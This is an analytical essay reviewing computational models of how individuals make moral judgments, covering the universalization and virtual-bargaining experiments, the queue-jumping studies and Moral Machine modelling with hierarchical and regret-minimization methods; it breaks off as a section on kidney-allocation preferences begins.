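U(n) is how well things go for everyone when n people use the hook, and nᵢ is the number who would use it if they felt free to. The model compares a world in which nobody uses the hook with one in which everyone interested does. τ sets the steepness, as in the logistic choice rule, and β sets which way a person leans when the two worlds are equally good. Suppose τ is 3, β is −1, and U is 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out. If too few people are interested to cause harm, the probability that the person says yes is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If everyone is interested, it is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 12%.

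Levine and colleagues compared universalization with four other models. The pessimistic outcome-based model assumes, contrary to the story, that everyone interested in the hook will use it, and evaluates whether one more user would then make a difference.

| Model | John's act is wrong if | Effect of everyone being interested | Effect of removing the danger to the fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A rule forbids it | None | None |
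| Outcome-based | One user makes things worse | None | None |
| Pessimistic outcome-based | One more user makes things worse after everyone interested has acted | None | None |
| Norm-based | Enough other people think it is wrong | Possibly less acceptance | None |
| Universalization | Things go worse if everyone interested acts | Less acceptance | More acceptance |

About 600 people judged either the low-interest or the high-interest version of this story or one of four similar ones. In the low-interest version, 76% accepted the act, compared with 44% in the high-interest version. The norm-based model might explain this difference, because participants could infer from the others' restraint that those people disapproved of the hook. A second experiment therefore kept the restraint the same and varied the danger. All the holidaymakers were interested in the hook but abstained out of loyalty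 to traditional fishing. John's act was accepted by 51% of participants when widespread use of the hook would have wiped out the fish, compared with 93% when it would have done no harm.

A further experiment tested whose welfare participants considered. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it, which would hurt the fishermen but not him. Acceptance still fell, from 71% when interest in the oil was low to 42% when it was high. Participants were apparently concerned about everyone who used the lake, not just about whether John's plan was self-defeating.

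Each participant in these experiments judged only one version. The gap of 32 percentage points between the first two groups suggests that at least about a third of people would have answered differently in the other version. A model of individuals would have to identify those people, which cannot be done from the gap alone.

### The people who never change their answer

In Levine and colleagues' Study 4a, each participant read the fishing story six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested in the hook. Some participants were told the fish would die out once seven people used the hook, and others were told this would happen once 13 did. Among the 350 of 700 recruits who passed the control questions, average acceptance fell most steeply where the number of interested people passed that threshold, as universalization predicts.

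This fall came entirely from the 27% of participants who changed their answer across the six versions. Another 55% judged John's act acceptable in all six, and 18% judged it unacceptable in all six.

Levine and colleagues fitted the universalization model only to this 27%, the only participants who showed signs of universalizing. They tried two versions of U(n). In the idealized version, welfare is constant up to the danger point, then drops to a lower constant level. In the other, U(n) came from the average ratings of a separate group, who said how much better or worse off the fishermen would be if various numbers of them used the hook. The version based on ratings fitted better, with an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 609 against 621. The AIC measures how improbable the data are under a model and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better.

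The two AICs can be converted into the average probability that each version of the model gave to people's actual answers. About 95 people gave six answers each, or some 570 in total. If the AIC was calculated over these individual answers, as its size suggests, the (geometric) average probability was about 59% for the model with measured utilities and about 58% for the idealised model, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The difference between the two versions is good evidence about how people see the story, but it hardly matters for predicting a particular answer. Even these modest figures come from the same answers that Levine and colleagues used to fit the model, and from people selected because their answers varied.

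A much cruder method would predict individuals better. It takes one of a person's six answers at random and assumes that the other five are the same. This would be right every time for the 73% who never changed their answer. Those who did change must have split their answers 5–1, 4–2 or 3–3, so an answer chosen at random would match, on average, between 40% and 67% of their others. Over the whole sample, the method would predict between 84% and 91% of the remaining answers correctly.

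A pooled universalization model could perfectly match the group's acceptance rate in every version and still do worse at predicting individual answers. At least 55% of participants accepted each version, so the model's best guess for any individual would always be "acceptable", the same as the majority baseline. If everyone who changed their answer did so exactly at the danger point, they would have accepted two of the six versions when the danger point was low and four when it was high. Always guessing "acceptable" would then be right 64% of the time for the low danger point and 73% for the high one.

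The crude method implies that acceptance should be the same however many people want the hook, so it cannot explain why the average falls. It also could not predict what anyone would say about a different story. A better model of individuals would combine the two approaches by identifying which participants respond to the number of people who want the hook. In principle, it would need only two answers from each person, one on each side of the danger point. Somebody who accepts the act on both sides probably always accepts it, while somebody who accepts it only on the safe side is probably universalizing. In practice, two answers would be less informative, because the low average probability suggests that the people who changed their answers did not all do so at the danger point.

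The 73% may also overstate how settled people's views are. Participants read nearly the same story six times in a row and could easily have repeated an earlier answer to be consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their sacrificial dilemmas on another day, but Levine and colleagues did not do the same with the fishing story, so its retest consistency and noise ceiling are unknown.

The same answers can also come from different reasoning. People who always accept John's act may be thinking about its actual results, or they may have noticed that no rule forbids it. People who always reject it may be following a rule, or they may disagree about the facts. In the group that rated the fishermen's welfare, 14.6% thought that even a single user would make things worse. An outcome-based model predicts that someone who believes this will answer no in every version.

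Levine and colleagues also told stories of this type to children aged 4 to 11. In one, a boy wants to take a stone for his collection from a path that would disappear if every child took one. The children's first answers showed the predicted effect of other people's interest. But 143 of the 180 children who judged both a low-interest and a high-interest story gave the same answer to both. Another 26 changed their answer in the direction universalization predicts, and 11 changed in the opposite direction. If those 11 changes were careless, and careless changes are equally likely in both directions, then about 11 of the 26 were careless too. That leaves about 15 children, or 8% of the 180, whose change is evidence of universalization.

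### The stranger at the door

The fishing story concerns how people judge acts that no existing rule covers, such as using the new hook. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, examined when people will set aside an existing rule. In their story, a wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to the property of Hank's neighbour, such as painting the mailbox blue, pouring bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. The obvious rule is that only the owner may alter or damage property. But if the stranger offers a million dollars for painting the mailbox, the neighbour would probably be delighted to let Hank paint it for a share of the money.

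The contractualist model here is virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. The idea comes from research on games in which players must coordinate without communicating. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Both players can work out that the first would not agree to B, so both choose A.

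In Hank's case, an agreement is possible if the stranger's money is more than enough to compensate the neighbour. A neighbour who would want $200 to put up with a blue mailbox would agree to share an offer of $1,000 but would have no reason to accept $100. The model therefore predicts that acceptance will rise with the stranger's offer and fall with the compensation the neighbour would want. A strict rule-based model predicts neither effect. A more lenient one, which treats worse damage as a more serious violation of the rule, predicts that acceptance will depend on the damage but not on the money.

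Levine and colleagues recruited 360 people and assigned 60 to each of six offers. Five were sums of money from $100 to $1 million, and the sixth was a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. Each participant gave a yes-or-no verdict on ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people estimated the minimum payment for which Hank would agree to the same damage to his own property.

For the main analysis, the researchers averaged the verdicts on each of the 50 combinations of a cash offer and a kind of damage. They then predicted the log odds of acceptance from the logarithms of the offer and the compensation. The coefficients were 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation, both highly significant. If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in the offer multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.37, and a tenfold increase in the compensation multiplies them by about 0.61. Virtual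 bargaining predicts the direction of both effects.

An outcome-based model predicts the same pattern, because a large offer can also outweigh the cost of the damage. To distinguish the two models, the researchers asked what Hank should do with the money. Many participants said he should give his neighbour half, and others chose sums that tended to match the compensation when the offer was large enough to cover it. In another experiment, Hank was offered a million dollars to paint the house of a stranger, Steve, while an unrelated accident had left Carol's house repainted too. Someone who cared only about total welfare should have told Hank to take the money and give it to charity, but only 1.8% of the 163 participants did. About 42% said he should take the offer and pay only Steve, and about 42% said he should refuse it. Nobody said he should pay only Carol.

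Refusal was even more common in the main experiment, where 59.7% of participants rejected every case they saw. This percentage probably excludes the people who read about the threat to Hank's son. The researchers report that 123 participants remained after they removed those who always refused, which implies a total of about 305. That is close to the 300 people who received cash offers and well below the 360 expected if the threat group were included.

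Among these 123 people, who sometimes said yes, the coefficient for compensation grew in size to −0.359, while the coefficient for the offer shrank to 0.0727 and was only just significant (p < 0.05). Levine and colleagues regard this as robust support for the family of models that includes virtual bargaining. The signs of the coefficients fit those models, but their relative sizes are less convincing. If people considered only the ratio of the offer to the neighbour's demand, the two coefficients would be equal in size. Instead, compensation mattered about five times as much as the offer, which is closer to the lenient rule-based model than the result for the full sample.

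The experiment's design may explain why the offer's coefficient fell by almost half. Each participant judged all ten kinds of damage but saw only one offer. A larger offer could therefore raise average acceptance by reducing the number of people who refused everything, and excluding those people from the analysis would remove that part of the effect.

Acceptance of the cash offers rarely exceeded 50%, so a pooled model would predict "no" for almost every person and case. Predicting that each person will repeat their first answer would match all ten answers for at least 59.7% of these participants.

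But that assumption would fail badly if the stakes changed. The vast majority of participants who read about the threat to Hank's son thought it acceptable to damage the neighbour's property. Because the researchers assigned people to offers at random, most of those who refused every cash offer would presumably also have found the damage acceptable if they had read about that threat. They gave the same answer across a narrow range of cases, which does not show that they would keep the rule whatever the consequences.

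Levine and colleagues suggest that some of the refusers may have been imagining a negotiation after all. They may have put a high value on everyone keeping to the rules, or expected the neighbour to be furious. The second possibility is plausible because participants do consider the neighbour's character. In two experiments with 727 people in total, participants were more likely to want Hank to accept the offer and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable than if he was unreasonable and very protective of his house. The researchers propose telling refusers that the neighbour would be happy with the deal, which should change the answers of those who were imagining a negotiation but not of those who were following a strict rule.

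Participants may also disagree about how much compensation the neighbour would want. Estimates varied enormously for every kind of damage, since people can imagine property of very different value, such as a cheap mailbox or an heirloom. For each kind of damage, the model uses a single figure, the 90th percentile of estimates from people who did not give verdicts. Asking each participant for their own estimate would be a simple way to adapt the model to individuals, and it might show that some apparent moral disagreements are really disagreements about how much the neighbour would want.

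Participants have nothing at stake in Hank's decision, but researchers have also tested contractualist choices with real money. *Contractualist Moral Decision Making* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2021) turned Hank's dilemma into a game in which one player must destroy another's ticket before the last five tickets can be handed out. In three experiments with 2,764 people, both the players' decisions and people's moral judgments were consistent with contractualism and hard to explain by rules or outcomes alone. *An Experimental and Computational Analysis of Agreement-based Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2023) then built a computational model of decisions in a similar paid task and concluded that the model needed an agreement-based process to capture the details of participants' behaviour. This paper is a short abstract and gives no figures for how well the model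 fits the group or any individual.

### Jumping the queue

Invented stories about hooks and strangers have the advantage that nobody has a ready-made answer to them, whereas everyone knows the rule about waiting in line and some exceptions to it. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), 301 people judged reasons for going to the front of a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped a spoon and needed another, one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and one just wanted a sandwich.

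Average acceptance varied gradually from case to case. Awad and colleagues took this as a first hint that people were not using a simple rule, because such a rule would make everyone accept a case or everyone reject it. That inference holds only if everyone uses the same rule. Suppose a third of people never allow queue-jumping, a third allow it only in emergencies, and a third allow it in emergencies and for anyone who isn't buying something. Two thirds would let the diabetic customer jump the queue, one third would let the customer who needs a spoon do so, and nobody would let the one who wants a sandwich. The averages would vary gradually even though each person followed a strict rule, and a model given each person's rule could predict all of their answers.

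The participants also rated how queue-jumping would affect various people and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did it. Their ratings of what would happen if everyone did it correlated most strongly with whether they accepted the act. This is closer to a test of individuals than the earlier experiments, since the same people gave the ratings and the verdicts. The rating task probably didn't change their verdicts, because the order of the two sets of questions made no detectable difference to the verdicts in any of the 25 cases. But their verdicts may have influenced their ratings, since someone who already disapproves of an act may exaggerate the harm it would do if it became common.

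Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, avoided this problem by calculating the consequences instead of asking people about them. They made short videos of a computer game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to go straight to it. Some of the game's 39 maps had plenty of room and water for everyone, while on others a narrow path or a single well would cause a jam if everyone left the line. To measure universalizability, the researchers simulated all eight characters taking the shortest route to the water on each map and compared the total time with that of an orderly queue. They also calculated four effects of the one character leaving the line, including the total time saved or lost and how many places other characters lost.

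The predictions of a regression using all five measures correlated at 0.89 with the average moral rating of each map, compared with 0.84 without universalizability. Including universalizability therefore raised the variance explained from about 70% to 79%, although Kwon and colleagues fitted and tested each regression on the same 39 maps.

They then fitted the full model to each participant's own ratings. Of the 49 people who gave moral judgments, 10 failed control questions, leaving 39. Universalizability was a significant predictor for 64% of participants, the places lost by others for 59%, total time for 51%, time lost by the characters who were held up for 31%, and inequality for 26%. On average, 2.3 of these five measures were significant for each person. This suggests that individuals combine several considerations rather than each relying only on universalizing, rules or outcomes.

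The percentages are only a rough guide to how people think. With 39 ratings and five related measures, a real but weak influence can easily fail to reach significance, and someone who rates inconsistently will appear to use fewer considerations than someone who rates carefully. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether a person's fitted weights predicted held-out ratings. Their data would suit such a test well because each person rated many maps on a fine scale. A researcher could fit the weights to a person's ratings of 30 maps, predict their ratings of the other nine, and compare the result with everyone else's average rating.

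Nobody in the queue experiment rejected every case, whereas more than half of the participants who judged cash offers for Hank did. On some of the queue maps, leaving the line harmed nobody, and participants answered on a scale from −50 to 50 instead of saying yes or no. The answer format could matter a great deal. In the universalization formula, suppose that someone has the same τ of 3 as before but a β of −6, which is a strong leaning towards acceptance. The probability of a yes is 99.8% when few people want the hook and 95% when everyone does. This person universalizes as much as the one with a β of −1 but will usually say yes to all six versions. Their reasoning might be visible in ratings even though yes-or-no answers would hide it. A hierarchical model with a separate τ and β for each participant could therefore describe people who always accept, always reject or change their answers,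 without assuming that they think in different ways.

### Several mechanisms in one mind

All of these researchers believe that people make moral judgments in more than one way. The 2020 fishing study does not present universalization as the only or main mechanism, and the 2024 study does not present virtual bargaining that way either. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) propose a theory of how the mechanisms fit together. Ideally, they argue, people whose interests conflict would negotiate until they found an arrangement that benefited all of them. Since this usually takes too much time and effort, people rely on shortcuts that produce roughly the same results.

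One kind of shortcut is to imagine a negotiation instead of holding one, as in virtual bargaining. The other is to settle on a general standard and reuse it instead of bargaining over each case. These standards include rules such as "don't damage other people's property" and ways of weighing one person's welfare against another's. In this theory, the deontological and utilitarian tendencies that dual-process theory sets against each other are both ways to approximate an agreement.

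The outcome people would agree to can differ from the one with the greatest total benefit. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would not agree to it. A standard solution from bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two gains. It gives each person five tokens, worth $5 and $10, for a product of 50 and a total of $15.

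The theory helps explain why one person might use different mechanisms at different times. A familiar rule is good enough for routine cases, and more laborious reasoning is worthwhile when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. The theory is less helpful for explaining why two people who read the same story use different mechanisms. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have taken steps towards a probabilistic model of virtual bargaining, and Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the general approach for AI systems.

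In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory, several of which are relevant to differences between people. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, call for models of agreement to include individual differences and standards of fairness, because strategic self-interest cannot explain judgments about unequal parties. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, note that people's judgments of fairness vary with their interests, relationships and moral convictions. They add that negotiators overestimate how far others will agree with them, so people may make the same mistake when they only imagine a negotiation. If so, a model of one person needs to include that person's biased estimate of what others would accept, and calculating the best deal accurately could make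 its predictions worse.

*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that the process people use depends on their preferences for particular kinds of judgment, not only on their mental capacity. Such preferences could be the kind of stable difference between people that a predictive model needs.

Other commentators doubt that agreement is the right foundation. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios in which bargaining theory identifies a rational solution. In one scenario, more than 80% of participants considered that solution immoral, so a model that treated it as the moral answer would have been wrong about them. In the other, "immoral" was the most common answer. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has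 trouble accounting for judgments about animals and people not yet born, and that rule-based and outcome-based theories can explain more than contractualists allow. Levine and her co-authors used the criticisms to revise the theory in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026).

The fishing study and the queue study both end with the question of whether the tendency to universalize is a stable trait, or whether most people universalize some of the time, depending on the case or on chance. Neither study can answer it, because participants judged only one type of problem on one occasion. An experiment could measure how strongly each person's ratings depended on universalizability in the queue game, then use this to predict that person's answers to the fishing story a few weeks later. If the predictions were accurate, a few dozen answers about queues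 would help a model predict judgments about fishing, voting or recycling. Otherwise, the model would need new answers from each person for every type of problem.

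## The Moral Machine: many people, thirteen answers each

The queue study had 39 ratings from each of 39 people. The Moral Machine, a website built by MIT researchers where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare, had millions of visitors, who typically gave little more than a dozen answers each. With so many people, the average answer is very precise. Predicting one visitor's answers is harder, because it depends on how much we can learn about that person from everyone else's answers.

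### The data

In every scenario, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses between two outcomes that kill different groups. One group may be the car's passengers, or both may be pedestrians. Pedestrians may be crossing with or against the signal. Twenty kinds of character can appear, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. Some scenarios contrast the groups in one respect, such as age or sex, while others mix characters at random. A session has 13 scenarios. The dataset contains 39.61 million choices by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026).

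The best-known results are averages. For each characteristic, the site's researchers calculated how much more often people spared characters who had it than characters who had its opposite, averaging over everything else in the scenario. The difference for youth is 49 percentage points. At that rate, in a simple choice between young and old, people would spare the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

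Two different populations could produce this average. In one, every visitor spares the young in a random 74.5% of choices. In the other, 74.5% of visitors always spare the young and the rest always spare the old. A pooled model would be right 74.5% of the time in both. A perfect model of each individual would do no better in the first population, but would be right every time in the second.

### From a scene to a choice

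Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe each outcome by counting each type of character it spares and recording details such as how many of them are crossing on red. They then convert these counts into more abstract features, so that an old man counts as one human, one male and one old person. The conversion they show turns 24 counts into 18 features. These features make learning faster because a choice about a girl is also evidence about how the person would treat a boy.

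The person's weight on each feature is the amount that feature adds to the utility of an outcome. Suppose a car can spare either two old men crossing on red or one girl crossing on green. The table gives one invented person's weights and, for simplicity, leaves out features such as sex.

| Feature | Weight | Two old men | One girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Young | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
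| Old | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility of sparing them | | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The girl's utility is 1.2 higher than the men's, so by the logistic choice rule the person has a 77% chance of sparing her. Someone who ignored age but had the same other weights would give the men a utility of 1.0 and the girl 0.8, and would spare her 45% of the time.

### Too few answers for separate models

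The obvious way to model individuals is to estimate each person's weights from that person's answers alone. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this for 1,303,778 visitors, who had made 18,254,285 choices, or about 14 each. They wanted models of people to vote on what a car should do. Running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so they averaged the weights into a single set. They proved that, under this averaged model, a wide range of voting rules would accept the option with the highest utility.

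The averaged model chose the same winner as a simulated vote of the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten, so averaging lost little information. These percentages don't measure how well the models predict people. Both sides of the comparison come from the fitted models, so the percentages would be just as high if the individual models predicted people's answers badly.

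The individual models were probably poor, because each had 23 weights and only about 14 answers to estimate them from. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for truly accurate models. They also tested their method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the estimated weights produced the correct group choice for 20 voters among five options in 74.6% of cases. With 100 answers per voter, this rose to 88.2%. In a related project on distributing donated food, many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and their models predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

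### Learning about one person from the group

Kim and colleagues' solution was a hierarchical model. It assumes that a group, such as the people of one country, has a typical weight for each feature, and that each member's weights vary around the typical ones:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights and w_g is the list of typical weights. The covariance matrix Σ_g describes how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. The model uses Bayes' rule to estimate all of these quantities at once, finding the values that best balance how well each person's weights explain that person's choices with how plausible those weights are for a member of the group.

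As a simplified example with one weight, suppose the typical weight on youth is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across people. One person's eight answers, taken alone, give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.8. The best estimate averages the two values, giving each an influence proportional to one over its variance. The variances are 0.16 for the group and 0.64 for the person's answers, so the group gets 80% of the influence and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7. If the person gave 128 answers that still led to an estimate of 1.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.2. Their answers would then get 80% of the influence, and the combined estimate would be 1.3.

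The covariance matrix lets the model estimate a person's weight on features that the person has rarely encountered. If weights on youth and infancy vary equally and correlate at 0.8, raising the estimate for youth by 0.2 raises the estimate for infancy by 0.16, even if the person has never seen a scenario with a baby. Kim and colleagues illustrated the method with 99 Danish visitors, using their 1,287 answers to estimate the Danish norm, the covariances and each visitor's weights.

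### Eight answers to fit, five to predict

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 visitors who had completed at least one session and kept each visitor's first 13 answers. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people and treated each sample as one group. They then fitted four models to everyone's first eight answers and predicted the other five. This tests how accurately each model predicts individual people's answers.

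| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, characters | Each kind of character | One set for everybody |
| Pooled, features | Each abstract feature | One set for everybody |
| Separate | Each abstract feature | Each person's, estimated alone |
| Hierarchical | Each abstract feature | Each person's, estimated with the group's help |

The gap between the two pooled models measures how much it helps to replace characters with abstract features. The gap between the hierarchical model and the pooled model with features measures how much it helps to know who is answering. This comparison is the most important one for predicting individuals. The gap between the hierarchical and separate models measures how much the group's data helps, including both the typical weights and the links between weights.

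Accuracy improved with sample size for the hierarchical model and both pooled models, but not for the separate model, which fits each person's answers independently. Kim and colleagues interpret the gaps between models as gains from abstraction, individual weights and group structure, but they present the accuracies only in a graph, without stating percentages. The sizes of the gaps matter because the smaller samples contain few test answers, so small gaps could be sampling error. With four people and 20 test answers, an accuracy of 75% in a single sample would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 128 people and 640 answers, it would be just under 2 points.

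Kim and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with response times, which they had not used to fit it. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American visitors, people took longer when the model gave the two options similar probabilities. The Rasch model predicts the same pattern for sacrificial dilemmas. The result suggests that the utilities reflect something about how difficult people find the choices. It is weaker evidence for the individual weights, because a pooled model would show the same pattern if some scenarios were difficult for nearly everyone.

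In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) replicated the work on different data because she worried that visitors to a game-like website might not take the questions seriously. She applied the model to a German laboratory study in which 201 people completed a virtual-reality driving task with 24 test dilemmas. The hierarchical model predicted 82% of held-out choices and outperformed both a pooled model and one that gave every feature equal weight. Its task was easier than on the Moral Machine because it had almost twice as many dilemmas per person and only six weights to estimate.

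Sivill also questioned the assumption that people's weights cluster closely around the group's. If a model assumes too little variation, its predictions for unusual people are too close to the typical answer. In the example above, assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.4 would cut the influence of the person's own eight answers from 20% to 6%. When Sivill allowed for wider variation, accuracy improved significantly.

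She reached her highest accuracy, 85.5%, by adding participants' stated principles to the model. Participants had rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from one to seven, and the model started each person's weights halfway between these ratings and the group's norm. The improvement varied considerably with how the data were divided. Participants gave the ratings after the driving task, so they may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. Asking about principles before the task, preferably on another day, would be a fairer test.

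Another of Sivill's experiments shows how much the method depends on the choice of features. She applied it to a study with 20 dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, for which she had to devise the features herself. Accuracy rose as she added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the fitting procedure did not converge. The Moral Machine website's design largely determines the features, but most moral questions have no ready-made list of them.

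### Using a neural network to find missing principles

A model can also fail because it has the wrong form, and millions of pooled answers are well suited to detecting this. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) studied 15,226,477 choices between two groups of pedestrians. They started with a rational-choice model, which adds up the utilities of the characters on each side and subtracts penalties if sparing them requires the car to swerve or if they are crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network on the same information about each scenario. The network could combine the information in almost any way, so its accuracy roughly showed how predictable the choices were.

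The usual way to improve a simple model is to study the cases where its predictions differ most from the data. In a large dataset, however, many of these cases are just noise. If f is the true rate at which people choose an option, g is the model's prediction and y is the observed answer, then on average

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + noise variance

So Agrawal and colleagues instead looked for cases where the simple model and the network differed most. They call this scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors the simple model could have avoided.

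The largest difference between the model and the data shows why this helps. In one scenario, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar scenarios, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 16.8% for the first scenario and the simple model predicted 11.5%, so changing the simple model to fit the 99.4% result would have been a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues attribute that result to noise, but 649 independent people would almost never produce it by chance. A recording fault or repeated answers from one source seems more likely.

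The simple model's differences from the network were more informative. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the example of a pregnant woman crossing illegally and a cat crossing legally, where the car must swerve to spare the woman. People spared her in 77.9% of choices. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the woman's higher utility. Several similar errors suggested that the simple model lacked a principle that humans should be saved over animals in almost all circumstances. Another set of errors suggested a principle of saving the young over the old.

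Agrawal and colleagues added these two principles and four similar ones, concerning sex, fitness, social status and the number of characters. In later rounds they added finer distinctions, such as pregnant women or doctors versus other people, and combinations of up to three factors. The accuracies below are for scenarios not used in fitting, except for the lookup table's. It predicts the majority answer to each scenario, and is tested on the same answers used to find that majority.

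| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Utilities of characters only | 71.9% |
| Utilities and penalties | 75.6% |
| With the six added principles | 76.0% |
| Final model | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table | 80.4% |

The final model was as accurate as the network and could still be interpreted. The pattern was similar in the earlier paper, which used about 12.5 million choices. There, the model with utilities and penalties was 76.3% accurate, adding the six principles raised this to 77.1%, and the network reached 77.4%. A model that gave every character the same utility reached only 57.1%, since counting characters doesn't help when both sides have the same number.

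The method also revealed three subtler patterns, which the researchers tested in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 online participants. People excluded criminals from the principle of saving humans over animals, sparing them over a dog 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they spared other people. They blamed children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them, and three of the four differences predicted for this pattern were statistically significant. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading towards someone participants tended to value less, such as a large man rather than an athlete, they treated that person almost as if he were crossing illegally. They gave people they valued more the benefit of the doubt. All four differences predicted for this third pattern were significant.

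Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) have since automated the method in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. Their reference model is Centaur, an AI model trained on many psychology experiments, and a second AI system rewrites the simple model to correct its errors. They tested this on choices between products, with 96 choices per person and parameters fitted separately for each person. Within five rounds, the rewritten models fitted every participant better, even after a penalty for extra parameters. A similar approach could work for moral choices if each person gave enough answers.

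### A typical visitor, not a particular one

The model's 76.8% accuracy measures how well it predicts a typical visitor's answers, because neither the model nor the network is given any information about who is answering. Even the lookup table incorrectly predicts the 19.6% of answers that went against the majority.

The table's 80.4% is also slightly too high as a limit for pooled models. If only two people answered a scenario on which opinion is evenly divided, the majority answer would match 75% of their answers on average, although nobody could predict new answers with more than 50% accuracy. The limit for a pooled model therefore probably lies between 76.8% and 80.4%. The final model has achieved at least 88% of the possible improvement over a coin toss. Discovering more principles that apply to everyone could add at most a few percentage points.

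Knowing the person might improve predictions further, but these data cannot show by how much. The minority answers could be firm personal convictions, as in the imaginary population where a quarter of people always spare the old, or they could be careless clicks. Asking people the same questions again would be the simplest way to tell, but a visitor who completes one session normally sees each scenario only once, so researchers cannot calculate retest consistency or an individual noise ceiling. If visitors were as consistent as the participants who answered sacrificial dilemmas a week apart, the ceiling would be between 86% and 92%, roughly 6 to 12 points above the lookup table. The actual ceiling could be lower, because website visitors may be less careful than recruited participants, or higher, because choices between people and pets are easier than most sacrificial dilemmas.

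A single session contains some evidence about stable differences between people. If it includes two similar choices between young and old, a person's two answers would agree 62% of the time in the imaginary population where everyone has the same leaning, and always in the divided one. The hierarchical model uses this kind of evidence, across many visitors, to estimate how much people differ. But consistency within a few minutes may partly reflect a passing mood or a rule adopted for the game. It is also weak evidence of which particular visitors are consistent.

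Most recent work with these data avoids the problem by studying groups. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country because 13 answers are too few for accurate individual models. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does the same for 137 countries, leaving out any that had fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios or whose model matched less than half of the answers used to fit it. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores AI systems by how closely nine average effects in their choices match the human averages. A system could get a perfect score without resembling any real person, because a population that agrees and one that is sharply divided can have the same averages.

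Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, do use individual visitors, choosing those who gave between 100 and 500 answers. They mainly compare ways of combining people's conflicting preferences, but such visitors' answers could also allow a much better test of individual prediction. A researcher could fit each person's weights to their earlier sessions and predict the later ones, with nearly as many answers per person as in studies of kidney allocation. However, people who return to the site dozens of times are probably unusual, and with millions of possible scenarios they would rarely see the same one twice. A simpler way to find out how many of the minority answers reflect settled views would be to ask a few hundred ordinary visitors to repeat their 13 scenarios a week later.

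## Who should get the kidney: hundreds of answers from each person

A visitor to the Moral Machine usually gives 13 answers, too few to estimate personal weights without also using other people's answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked a few dozen people up to 600 questions each about which of two patients should receive a kidney. That is enough to fit a separate model to each person, with plenty of answers left to test it. Some questions came up many times, so the researchers could also measure how often people contradicted themselves.

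This choice is more realistic than the runaway trolley dilemma. There are too few kidneys, and a donated kidney is often compatible with several patients on the waiting list, so someone has to decide who gets it.

### Sixty choices in each of ten sessions

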